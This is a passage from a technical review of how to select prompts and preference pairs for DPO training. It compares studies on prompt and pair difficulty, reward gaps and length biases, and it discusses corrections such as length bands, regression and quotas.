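| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts helped all three policies, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. For Tulu, results from the three draws of easier prompts ranged from 28.2% to 30.8%, so random variation between draws is unlikely to explain the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the difference was negligible.

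Tulu and Mistral both did slightly better when trained without the hardest quarter of the prompts than when trained on all of them. Training on only the easiest 30% helped more.

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

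The AlpacaEval 2 gains are probably a little inflated, because 30% was the share that did best on that benchmark. The Arena-Hard gains over the full set are 1.3 and 1.9 points, small enough to be noise. The AlpacaEval 2 advantage over the full set still held, at 3.1 and 2.5 points, when two other reward models scored Tulu's responses.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to make the hard prompts useful. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later didn't help, and neither did choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five. They also took chosen responses from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. One version matched the full set's 34.4%, and another scored 26.1%. They conclude that the limit is the policy's capacity rather than the quality of the chosen responses.

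The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Responses from another model also differ in style, which could cancel the benefit of better content. Some of the lowest-scoring prompts may have no good answer. For example, the Phaistos Disc is undeciphered, so sampling more translations of it only produces more made-up ones. The reward model may also give some prompts low scores regardless of the response.

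The experiment doesn't fully separate prompt difficulty from pair difficulty either. Every pair consisted of the best and worst of five samples, but the reward gap between them could vary. If hard prompts tended to produce five similarly poor responses, their pairs also had smaller gaps, and those smaller gaps may have made the results worse. The RIP filter from the previous section, which also did well by avoiding prompts with low-scoring rejected responses, has the same ambiguity.

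A developer who scores prompts with a language-model judge should be especially careful applying these results. Djuhera and colleagues found that reward scores in public DPO datasets tended to rise with judged difficulty, for both chosen and rejected responses, with a code dataset as the main exception. By the mean-reward measure, many prompts their judge called hard would count as easy. Their rewards came from responses already in the datasets, not from samples of one policy, so this doesn't refute GPT-4o's close agreement with mean reward on UltraFeedback. But it does mean that dropping the prompts a judge calls hard could remove the ones the policy would learn most from.

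### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied the difficulty of whole preference pairs. They recorded how many training steps a model needed before it reliably favored the chosen response in each of 300 held-out pairs. Across 40 runs with four models, the pairs were learned in much the same order, so some pairs really are harder to learn than others.

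Checking every pair after every step is expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss instead:

1. It splits the labeled pairs randomly into two halves and trains a DPO model on each.
2. It computes the DPO loss of every pair under the model that didn't train on it.
3. It repeats this with two more random splits and averages the three losses for each pair.
4. It keeps the pairs with the lowest loss and trains the policy on them from easiest to hardest.

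Validation loss correlated at about 0.93 with the number of steps needed to learn a pair. Computing this loss requires labels, so using it can improve training but can't reduce labeling costs.

A Mistral 7B model trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 27.1%, against 15.1% with ordinary DPO. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 24.9% and 18.2%. Arena-Hard scores rose by 6.6 points for Mistral and 8.2 for Llama. The ordinary DPO figures came from an earlier paper rather than a new run, so differences in training setup may account for some of the gain. In Gao and colleagues' own comparisons, judged by a reward model, training on the easier pairs also gave better results for all four models they tried.

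They then trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, going from easy pairs to hard ones. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models can use harder examples. They estimated each peak by fitting a parabola to the results of ten runs, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

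Another possible explanation is that the hard pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped. This shows only that the hard pairs aren't mostly mislabeled, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. In a more selective test, they reversed only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM classified as wrong, which raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Correcting labels therefore helped much less than removing hard pairs, at least when ArmoRM was used to choose which labels to correct.

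Some of the hardest pairs have wrong labels. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the phrase, while the chosen one also adds travel-brochure text. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as likely mislabeled, and performance dropped more on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data. By contrast, pairs near the point where performance began to decline had correct labels but involved tasks such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino.

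Response length and reward margin couldn't replace validation loss as measures of difficulty. Hard pairs tended to have longer responses and lower reward margins, but the easy, medium and hard groups overlapped heavily on both, whether ArmoRM or GPT-4 supplied the scores. A pair can therefore have a large reward margin and still be hard for the policy to learn.

Removing hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened partly because the discarded pairs contained much of the mathematics, and partly because the model often gave correct answers in a chatty style that the grading software couldn't parse. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower than with ordinary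 DPO.

### The case for small gaps

Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. Qi and colleagues score each pair by its implicit reward gap under a model already trained with DPO. Validation loss under such a model is −log σ(gap), so a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. Ranking pairs from smallest gap to largest is therefore the same as ranking them from highest loss to lowest. The two papers use different models to compute the score.

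Qi and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps in each of four datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Selecting for small gaps beat random selection on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The method also beat a baseline that Qi and colleagues call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. That comparison is not a fair test of Selective DPO, because the baseline kept 10% of the data instead of 50% and, as Qi and colleagues describe it, selected for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty rather than low validation loss.

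The theoretical argument for small gaps starts from the weight that DPO gives each pair, σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the gap. The weight rises as the gap falls, and it keeps rising below zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. With β set to 1, the weight is 0.12 for a gap of 2, 0.50 for 0, 0.88 for −2 and 0.98 for −4. Qi and colleagues write that the weight is largest when the gap is zero, which is true only among gaps of zero or more.

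Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the weight approaches 1 for large negative gaps, but they set this case aside because such gaps are undesirable in well-aligned data. However, a footnote specifies that their selection rule ranks pairs by the gap's numerical value rather than its absolute value, so it takes the most negative gaps first. If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every pair in the selected tenth has a negative gap. Some of these pairs correct real mistakes by the scoring model and others have wrong labels, but both kinds get a high weight.

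Another weakness of the argument is that a pair's weight in training depends on the gap under the policy being trained, but Qi and colleagues computed gaps with a different model. At the start of DPO, the policy's gap is zero for every pair, so all pairs get the same weight.

One result from Qi and colleagues suggests that pairs with the most negative gaps are harmful. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, starting with the pairs that had the smallest gaps. The smallest 10% gave a RewardBench accuracy of 70.6%, slightly above the 70.1% from the full dataset, but the smallest 5% gave only 62.8%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs were enough for 73.3%. If wrong labels were concentrated at the bottom of the ranking, that would explain the drop,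 but they didn't test this.

### Gaps measured by an outside judge

Other studies measure pair difficulty by the explicit gap, the difference between the scores that a reward model or another judge gives the two responses. These studies mostly favor large gaps. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separate difficulty from errors in measuring it by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. Pairs with larger gaps gave better results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, especially with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs, those with the largest gaps, often matched or beat training on the full dataset, and the advantage persisted when they added noise to the scores.

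*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It shows that, under the Bradley-Terry model, larger and more consistent preference differences bring the loss measured on a sample closer to its expected value. *Less is More* (2025) also selects pairs with large margins. It combines explicit and implicit margins because any single reward model may be noisy.

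In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask whether close pairs are bad data or DPO just uses them badly. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and DPO did worse as the pairs got closer. They suspect the cause is likelihood displacement. DPO only rewards an increase in the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected one falls faster. When the responses are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

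Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, then ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses of the closest pairs, about a tenth of the data. Compared with plain DPO, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. When they moved about a quarter of the pairs to supervised training, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 6.5%, below plain DPO.

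Even if MixDPO works, it isn't a reason to buy labels for close pairs. Supervised training uses only the chosen response, and when two responses are nearly equal in quality, imitating either one should work about as well.

Pang and colleagues also ran Selective DPO as a baseline, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and its earlier success only partly carried over. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the instruction-tuned version, its length-controlled rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Dropping hard pairs is therefore not a safe default for every model and training setup.

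### Changing the prompt but not the gap

To isolate the effect of prompt difficulty, an experiment must control the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closest in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They generated 48,000 prompts that each combine four, five or six constraints, such as "include exactly seven parentheses", and used code to check whether a response met them. They could compare prompts with different numbers of constraints while keeping the gap fixed, for example by always choosing a response that met three more constraints than the rejected one.

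They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each set, using the same number of pairs. The table shows how often each trained model satisfied every constraint in a prompt, both on IFEval, a public test of similar but simpler prompts, and on their own six-constraint test.

| Constraints in training prompts | Gap of 3, IFEval | Gap of 3, six-constraint test | Gap of 2, IFEval | Gap of 2, six-constraint test |
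|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 79.7% | 14.3% | 79.4% | 14.8% |
| Five | 79.5% | 14.7% | 78.6% | 13.6% |
| Six | 77.8% | 12.3% | 76.7% | 12.9% |

Training on the hardest prompts gave the worst results, even when the test prompts were just as hard. The effect was modest, and it appeared with pairs drawn from independent samples. When Kim and colleagues instead used a tree search to create pairs that begin with the same words, six-constraint prompts with a gap of 3 did about as well as four-constraint ones.

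Pair difficulty mattered more than prompt difficulty. When prompts had four constraints and the chosen response met all four, narrowing the gap between the chosen and rejected responses from three constraints to one cut the IFEval score from 79.2% to 74.1%. Increasing the number of constraints in the prompt from four to six, with the gap fixed, lowered the score by only 1.9 to 2.7 points. Datasets that mixed wide and narrow gaps sometimes did better than those with only wide gaps, so close pairs may still be useful in small numbers.

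The labels in this experiment were exact because code produced them. Labeling errors therefore can't explain why close pairs did worse, and a developer who pays for more accurate labels shouldn't expect the problem to disappear. Hard prompts also yielded fewer usable pairs from the same amount of sampling, because the policy succeeded on them less often.

The number of constraints is closer to judged complexity than to measured difficulty, and code can't check the responses to most real preference prompts.

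### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from calling two different gaps by the same name. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that explicit and implicit gaps often give contradictory evaluations of the same pair. Their proposed score, alignment potential, measures how far the policy's implicit gap falls short of the explicit one. The score is high when a judge rates one response well above the other but the policy hasn't learned that difference.

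This fits the information calculation, in which the most valuable label was on a pair that was hard to predict but easy to judge. Suppose the policy favors an invented translation of the Phaistos Disc over an admission of ignorance. The explicit gap is large and the implicit gap is negative, so the pair is well worth training on. A pair of invented translations has a small gap by either measure, so it isn't worth training on. If one reference list is complete and another is missing an entry, the explicit gap may be large, but training on the pair improves the policy little if it already favors the complete list.

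A large explicit gap and a small implicit gap can therefore both be good signs. But selecting for a small implicit gap alone also picks up mislabeled pairs and pairs with no real difference.

This doesn't settle the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, because both used implicit gaps. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with models trained from the same starting point as the policy, while Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already completed full preference training. The two groups also kept very different shares of the data. Qi and colleagues' baselines don't include the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps under their own scoring model, which would have been the most direct test.

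Qi and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, as did Xiao and colleagues, yet one study favored hard data and the other favored easy data. The better explanation is that one ranked prompts and the other ranked pairs, since a prompt with a low mean reward can still produce a pair with a large reward gap. The policy's capacity can't explain the difference because both studies trained the same model. Xiao and colleagues also sampled their pairs from the policy, whereas Qi and colleagues used existing ones. The two studies' scores aren't comparable, since the same Tulu model, before any DPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 18.1% in one and 2.6% in the other.

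Capacity probably matters within a study. Gao and colleagues' larger Qwen models could use more of the hard pairs, and Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had the greatest advantage for small models. But capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same size and base model, yet hard prompts put only Tulu at a clear disadvantage. The two models differ in their later training, so a policy may be able to use more hard data as its training proceeds.

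How far this extends to the strongest current models is unknown. Extending the Qwen trend linearly would put the best share at 100% for a model of about 26 billion parameters, but three sizes from one model family are too few to support that. Most of these experiments also used labels from reward models or other automatic judges, which cost about the same for any pair. When people do the labeling, they also judge close pairs less reliably.

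## Biases toward long, short and unusual prompts

A developer who labels the top tenth of a difficulty ranking selects for anything that makes a prompt's score extreme. That includes difficulty, but also length, odd formats and missing information, and how much each one matters depends on the scorer.

### Judged complexity and long prompts

Language-model judges tend to rate longer prompts as more complex. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate medical instructions from 1 to 10 and report a strong but nonlinear correlation between rating and length. They give no coefficient, but they list the average length and rating for each of their ten datasets, and the correlation between those averages is 0.53. It rises to 0.73 without the prompts built from Wikipedia concepts. Those prompts had the highest average rating, 8.8, but were less than a quarter as long as the PubMedQA prompts, which had an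 average rating of 7.95. These correlations between averages don't measure how closely ratings follow length among individual prompts.

In 2025, Mirza and colleagues found a strong correlation between Evol Complexity scores and input length across individual examples. Their own scorer, which learned from how often models fail, showed no such correlation. They caution that the correlation doesn't prove Evol Complexity relies on length, but its training data make this plausible. The last rewrite of a seed prompt is 50 to 100 words longer than the original and usually has a higher label, so a model could predict many of those labels just by counting words.

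Evol Complexity must also measure something other than length, because it selected better instruction-tuning data than prompt length did on both of Liu and colleagues' pools. Some of the correlation with length is legitimate. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, found that models generally did worse as instructions got longer or contained more constraints, and that they almost never perfectly followed instructions longer than 6,000 words. Mirza and colleagues therefore go too far in calling any correlation between score and length spurious.

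DEITA also favors long conversations, because it sums the scores of all the turns. The average ShareGPT conversation in Mirza and colleagues' data had 7.8 turns, so even at the minimum of one point per turn, it would exceed the top single-prompt score of about 6. Mirza and colleagues average the turn scores instead, which removes the advantage of length but makes a hard question followed by "thanks" score lower than the same question alone. For preference data, it may make more sense to score only the last message, with the earlier turns as context, since the two responses usually answer that message.

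### Perplexity and short responses

Liu and colleagues' high-perplexity examples include very short responses because perplexity depends on the average loss per token. The opening of a response is usually the hardest part to predict, and a long response has many easier tokens to offset it. Suppose each of the first five tokens has a loss of 3 and every later token has a loss of 1. A 5-token response then has a perplexity of 20, a 20-token response 4.5, and a 200-token response 2.9. The same arithmetic applies to prompts, so ranking a pool by prompt perplexity will tend to favor short fragments.

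*MIRA* (2026), which deals with data for a training stage before instruction tuning, also found that perplexity scores fall sharply as texts get longer. But an overall trend between length and score doesn't always predict which texts a selection rule will pick, so developers should check the selected data directly. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), a rule that picks the most predictable responses selected reasoning responses averaging about 9,800 tokens, while the rest averaged about 15,400, even though longer responses had higher average log-probabilities. The paper attributes this to the length of the individual reasoning steps, which had a much stronger influence than total length.

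### IFD and open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues, who introduced IFD, drew 100 instructions from the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD scores and 100 from the 5% with the lowest, then had ChatGPT rate them on six qualities. The high-IFD group was rated higher on scope, complexity, depth and knowledge required, and lower on clarity and simplicity, with the largest difference in simplicity. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that IFD measures difficulty. The lower clarity makes this less certain, because an unclear instruction also does little to help a model predict the response.

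*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD score as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. A developer can't determine from the score alone whether that interpretation is right for a given prompt.

IFD also changes the mix of tasks. The most common requests in the top 5% were to write a story (119 examples), generate a story (98) and generate a list (66). In the bottom 5%, they were to rewrite a sentence (155) and edit a sentence (89). This shifts the preference-labeling budget toward creative requests, such as naming a bakery, where the better response is often a matter of taste.

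Short responses can have very high or very low IFD scores. The one-word answer to the bread question in the earlier example had an IFD close to 1. In a real example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks which emotion a tweet expresses, the tweet contains the word "frustrated", and the answer is "Frustration". The loss is 6.593 without the prompt and 0.601 with it, so IFD is 0.091. The high loss without the prompt makes the score small because it is the denominator, although Li and colleagues write that it makes the score large.

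Perplexity and IFD also favor particular data sources. Perplexity probably selected extra data from FLAN, which has many brief answers, and IFD from ShareGPT, which contains chatbot conversations. Ivison and colleagues write the reverse, but their explanation of the AlpacaEval scores, which rise with training on GPT-written text, works only if the two are swapped.

### Hard prompts and broken prompts

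A prompt can get a high difficulty score because its task is unclear. The WildChat prompts that Yu and colleagues examined include 279 that are mostly story excerpts and don't indicate whether the user wanted a continuation, a summary or an edit. Others consist only of code. A complexity judge may rate these prompts as complex because they contain a lot of material, and the policy's responses may get low rewards because the task isn't stated.

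Missing context has a similar effect. If a user writes "Summarize the attached report" and attaches nothing, a policy that invents a summary fails every time. The prompt might still be worth labeling if some responses are requests for the report, just as the Phaistos Disc prompt is useful when a response states that the script is undeciphered.

Prompts in rare languages can have high perplexity and high failure rates because the policy's training data contained little of the language. These are still good prompts, and a developer may especially want them labeled, but only by people who read the language. Unsafe requests can look difficult because refusals tend to be short and get low rewards. Whether to label them depends on whether this round of training is meant to teach the policy when to refuse.

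### The WildChat audit

Yu and colleagues used the usefulness ratings from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, described earlier, to check how well RIP removes bad prompts. They counted a prompt as low quality if both models rated it 4 or 5, the two worst scores. In a separate check, the same two models answered each prompt three times, and the researchers counted a prompt as unsafe if any response was a refusal for safety reasons.

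| Prompts kept | Low quality | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Rejected response has a high reward | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Rejected response is long | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Reward gap is small | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three conditions (RIP) | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The filter removed most low-quality prompts but also many acceptable ones. Applied to all 20,000 prompts, these rates mean RIP kept about 400 of 4,580 low-quality prompts (9%) and 4,130 of 15,420 others (27%). Nearly three quarters of the prompts it discarded were ones the auditors had not judged low quality.

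The auditors were language models, so these percentages are estimates. The team found that prompts rated 4 or 5 were very poor, but some poor prompts got better ratings, so the true share may be higher than 22.9%. The rating instructions emphasized concision, which could also have worsened the ratings of long but valid prompts. The safety figures measure refusals, so they include harmless requests that a cautious model turned down. Yu and colleagues had already removed prompts labeled as non-English, so the audit provides little evidence about rare languages.

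RIP has a length bias too, because it requires a long rejected response. It tended to remove a group of 646 prompts that asked for a very short chat message, even though the request was clear and the user wanted a short response. Yu and colleagues argue that the policy learns less from such responses, but a policy that never trains on them may get worse at being brief. Removing every unsafe prompt causes a similar problem, because the policy then gets no training in refusing.

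### Filtering or rewriting broken prompts

Most corrections for length or topic assume that the prompts are valid, so removing broken ones first makes sense. In a validity filter, a judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the prompt makes clear what the user wants and includes the necessary material. The question shouldn't cover concision or difficulty, because that would bring back the biases the filter is supposed to prevent. Unsafe requests and prompts in rare languages need their own groups with suitable labelers, because a validity judge might otherwise discard them.

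Yu and colleagues' experiments with usefulness judges are the closest test on preference data, and their results were mixed. They used the judge as the only filter, so they don't show whether a validity check improves a difficulty ranking.

A developer can also rewrite broken prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* started with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and had the policy write two responses to each. If the lower of the two rewards fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticized the prompt on seven qualities, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and then rewrote it, for up to three rounds. With DPO on Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.8% with the rewritten prompts and 11.9% with the originals. Filtering the originals with RIP gave 8.6%, so RIP's success on WildChat did not extend to this dataset.

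Much of the improvement came from having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, even without the criticism. The win rate was 16.2% when it rewrote every prompt once without the criticism and 19.5% with the criticism. In a human evaluation, 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. Rewriting costs about a quarter of a cent per prompt, much less than a human label. But real users will still write unclear prompts, so a policy trained only on clear ones may get less practice at asking users what they mean.

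### Ranking within length bands

To keep long prompts from filling the shortlist, a developer can sort the pool into length bands and take the highest-scoring prompts from each, in proportion to the band's share of the pool. The invented pool below has nine prompts, and the developer can label three of them.

| Prompt | Words | Complexity score | Rank overall | Rank in band | Score minus expected score |
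|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I freeze bread? | 4 | 1.2 | 9 | 3 | −0.35 |
| Suggest a name for my bakery. | 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 2 | −0.29 |
| Prove that any six people include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers. | 13 | 3.0 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Plan a two-day hike | 60 | 3.4 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Make an email more polite | 70 | 2.6 | 7 | 3 | −0.64 |
| Find the bug in a short function | 80 | 3.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.48 |
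| Summarize an article | 700 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | −0.39 |
| Find contradictions between two leases | 800 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Put forty references into one style | 900 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 | −0.14 |

Without bands, the developer labels the three longest prompts, which are the leases, the article and the routine reference list. If the developer chooses one prompt from each band instead, they label the leases, the proof and the bug.

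Length bands can also let in junk prompts. If the pool contained a four-word fragment with a score of 3.2, it would take the proof's place, even though it would not have made the overall top three, so the validity filter should run first. Narrowing the bands removes more of the length bias but may leave too few prompts in each band to choose from.

None of the studies discussed here tested length bands for choosing preference prompts, though some used them to analyze scores. *MIRA* compared scorers within length bins. *Imag-Eval* (2026), which studied prompts for image generators, compared difficulty levels using only prompts of similar length.

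### Regressing the score on length

A regression makes the adjustment without bands. The developer fits a curve that predicts the score from the length, then ranks prompts by how far their actual score exceeds the prediction. A logarithm is a reasonable choice because an extra 50 words matter more in a short prompt than in a long one. For the nine prompts, the fitted line is:

Expected score = 0.735 + 1.357 · log₁₀(words)

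The proof has an expected score of 2.25 and an actual score of 3.0, so its adjusted score is 0.75. The reference list has an expected score of 4.74 and an actual score of 4.6, so its adjusted score is −0.14. The top three prompts are the same as with bands. In a real pool they could differ, because a regression corrects only the average score at each length. If scores vary more among long prompts, long prompts can still take most of the top ranks.

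Both methods also remove any real difficulty that comes with length. A developer who has measured difficulty for a sample of prompts can check for this by regressing difficulty on both length and the complexity score. If the score adds no predictive power beyond length, counting words would work just as well. *Imag-Eval* ran a similar regression and found that the number and structure of the elements in a prompt explained much more of the variation in accuracy than length did.

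The nearest test on preference data concerns response length. Qi and colleagues divided each response's implicit reward by its token count before computing the gap, but this did not improve the selected data. They suggest longer responses may carry more information for training. Choosing the longest 10% of pairs in the Skywork dataset beat random selection on RewardBench but did clearly worse than choosing pairs by the unadjusted gap.

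### Quotas, cutoffs and random prompts

Quotas fix how many prompts come from each task or language, so that stories or long code problems can't fill most of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues similarly chose the highest-rated prompts within each medical dataset, but they didn't compare this with ranking all the prompts together.

Mirza and colleagues tested quotas in instruction tuning, on a pool dominated by two of seven task types. DEITA's selection made the imbalance worse, even though it skips near-duplicates. Their own method restored the balance, but the resulting model was no better, and random selection scored slightly but not significantly higher. On preference data, Yu and colleagues limited how many prompts could share an InsTag tag. The best of their ten settings did slightly better on the validation set than a random sample of the same size (0.1831 versus 0.1820), but with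 so many settings, that may be luck. The other nine ranged from 0.1797 to 0.1821. A quota by language would be easy to add, but these studies don't show whether it would help.

Another correction is to drop the most extreme scores. The usual IFD cutoff at 1 does this, and a developer could also skip the top 1% or 5% of any ranking. The top of a ranking probably contains many broken prompts, but also the hardest valid ones. When Yu and colleagues removed the quarter of preference prompts with the highest IFD, the validation reward was almost the same as with all the prompts. Most developers would remove far fewer, so this result doesn't show whether a small cut helps.

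Finally, a developer can reserve part of the labeling budget for random prompts. If 4,000 of 20,000 labels go to a random sample of the pool, a language that makes up 1% of the pool will get about 40 labels even if the scorer rates its prompts far too low. The developer can also train one model on those 4,000 prompts and another on 4,000 selected ones to see whether the scorer is worth using. Random selection has been hard to beat in several experiments, so reserving these labels should do little harm, though none of the studies discussed here tested such a mixture on preference data.

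| Correction | Closest test on preference data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity filter | Usefulness judges, without a difficulty ranking | Mixed |
| Rewriting weak prompts | DPO on UltraFeedback | Clear gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Length bands | None | Unknown |
| Regression on prompt length | None; Qi and colleagues adjusted for response length | No gain from that adjustment |
| Quotas | A limit on prompts per tag | Mixed |
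| Dropping the extreme top | Removing the highest quarter by IFD | Almost no change |
| Adding random prompts | None | Unknown |

### Length skew in the finished pairs

Even a well-balanced set of prompts can produce skewed preference pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, three methods that estimate how much each training example helps on a target set. The chosen response was shorter than the rejected one in 40.3% of pairs in the full pool of human preferences, and in 39.9% of a random tenth of the pool. Among the 10% of pairs that each method ranked highest, the share was 80.6% for TracIn, 57.2% for influence functions and 45.3% for TRAK.

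These methods don't measure difficulty, but any selection rule that looks at pairs could cause a similar shift. A policy trained on the TracIn selection might learn that shorter is better, although most labelers in the pool preferred the longer response. The study did not test whether the skew caused the performance drop that came with aggressive selection. In instruction tuning, *ProDS* replaced its selected 5% of Alpaca with examples on similar topics that had the longest possible responses, and performance barely changed.
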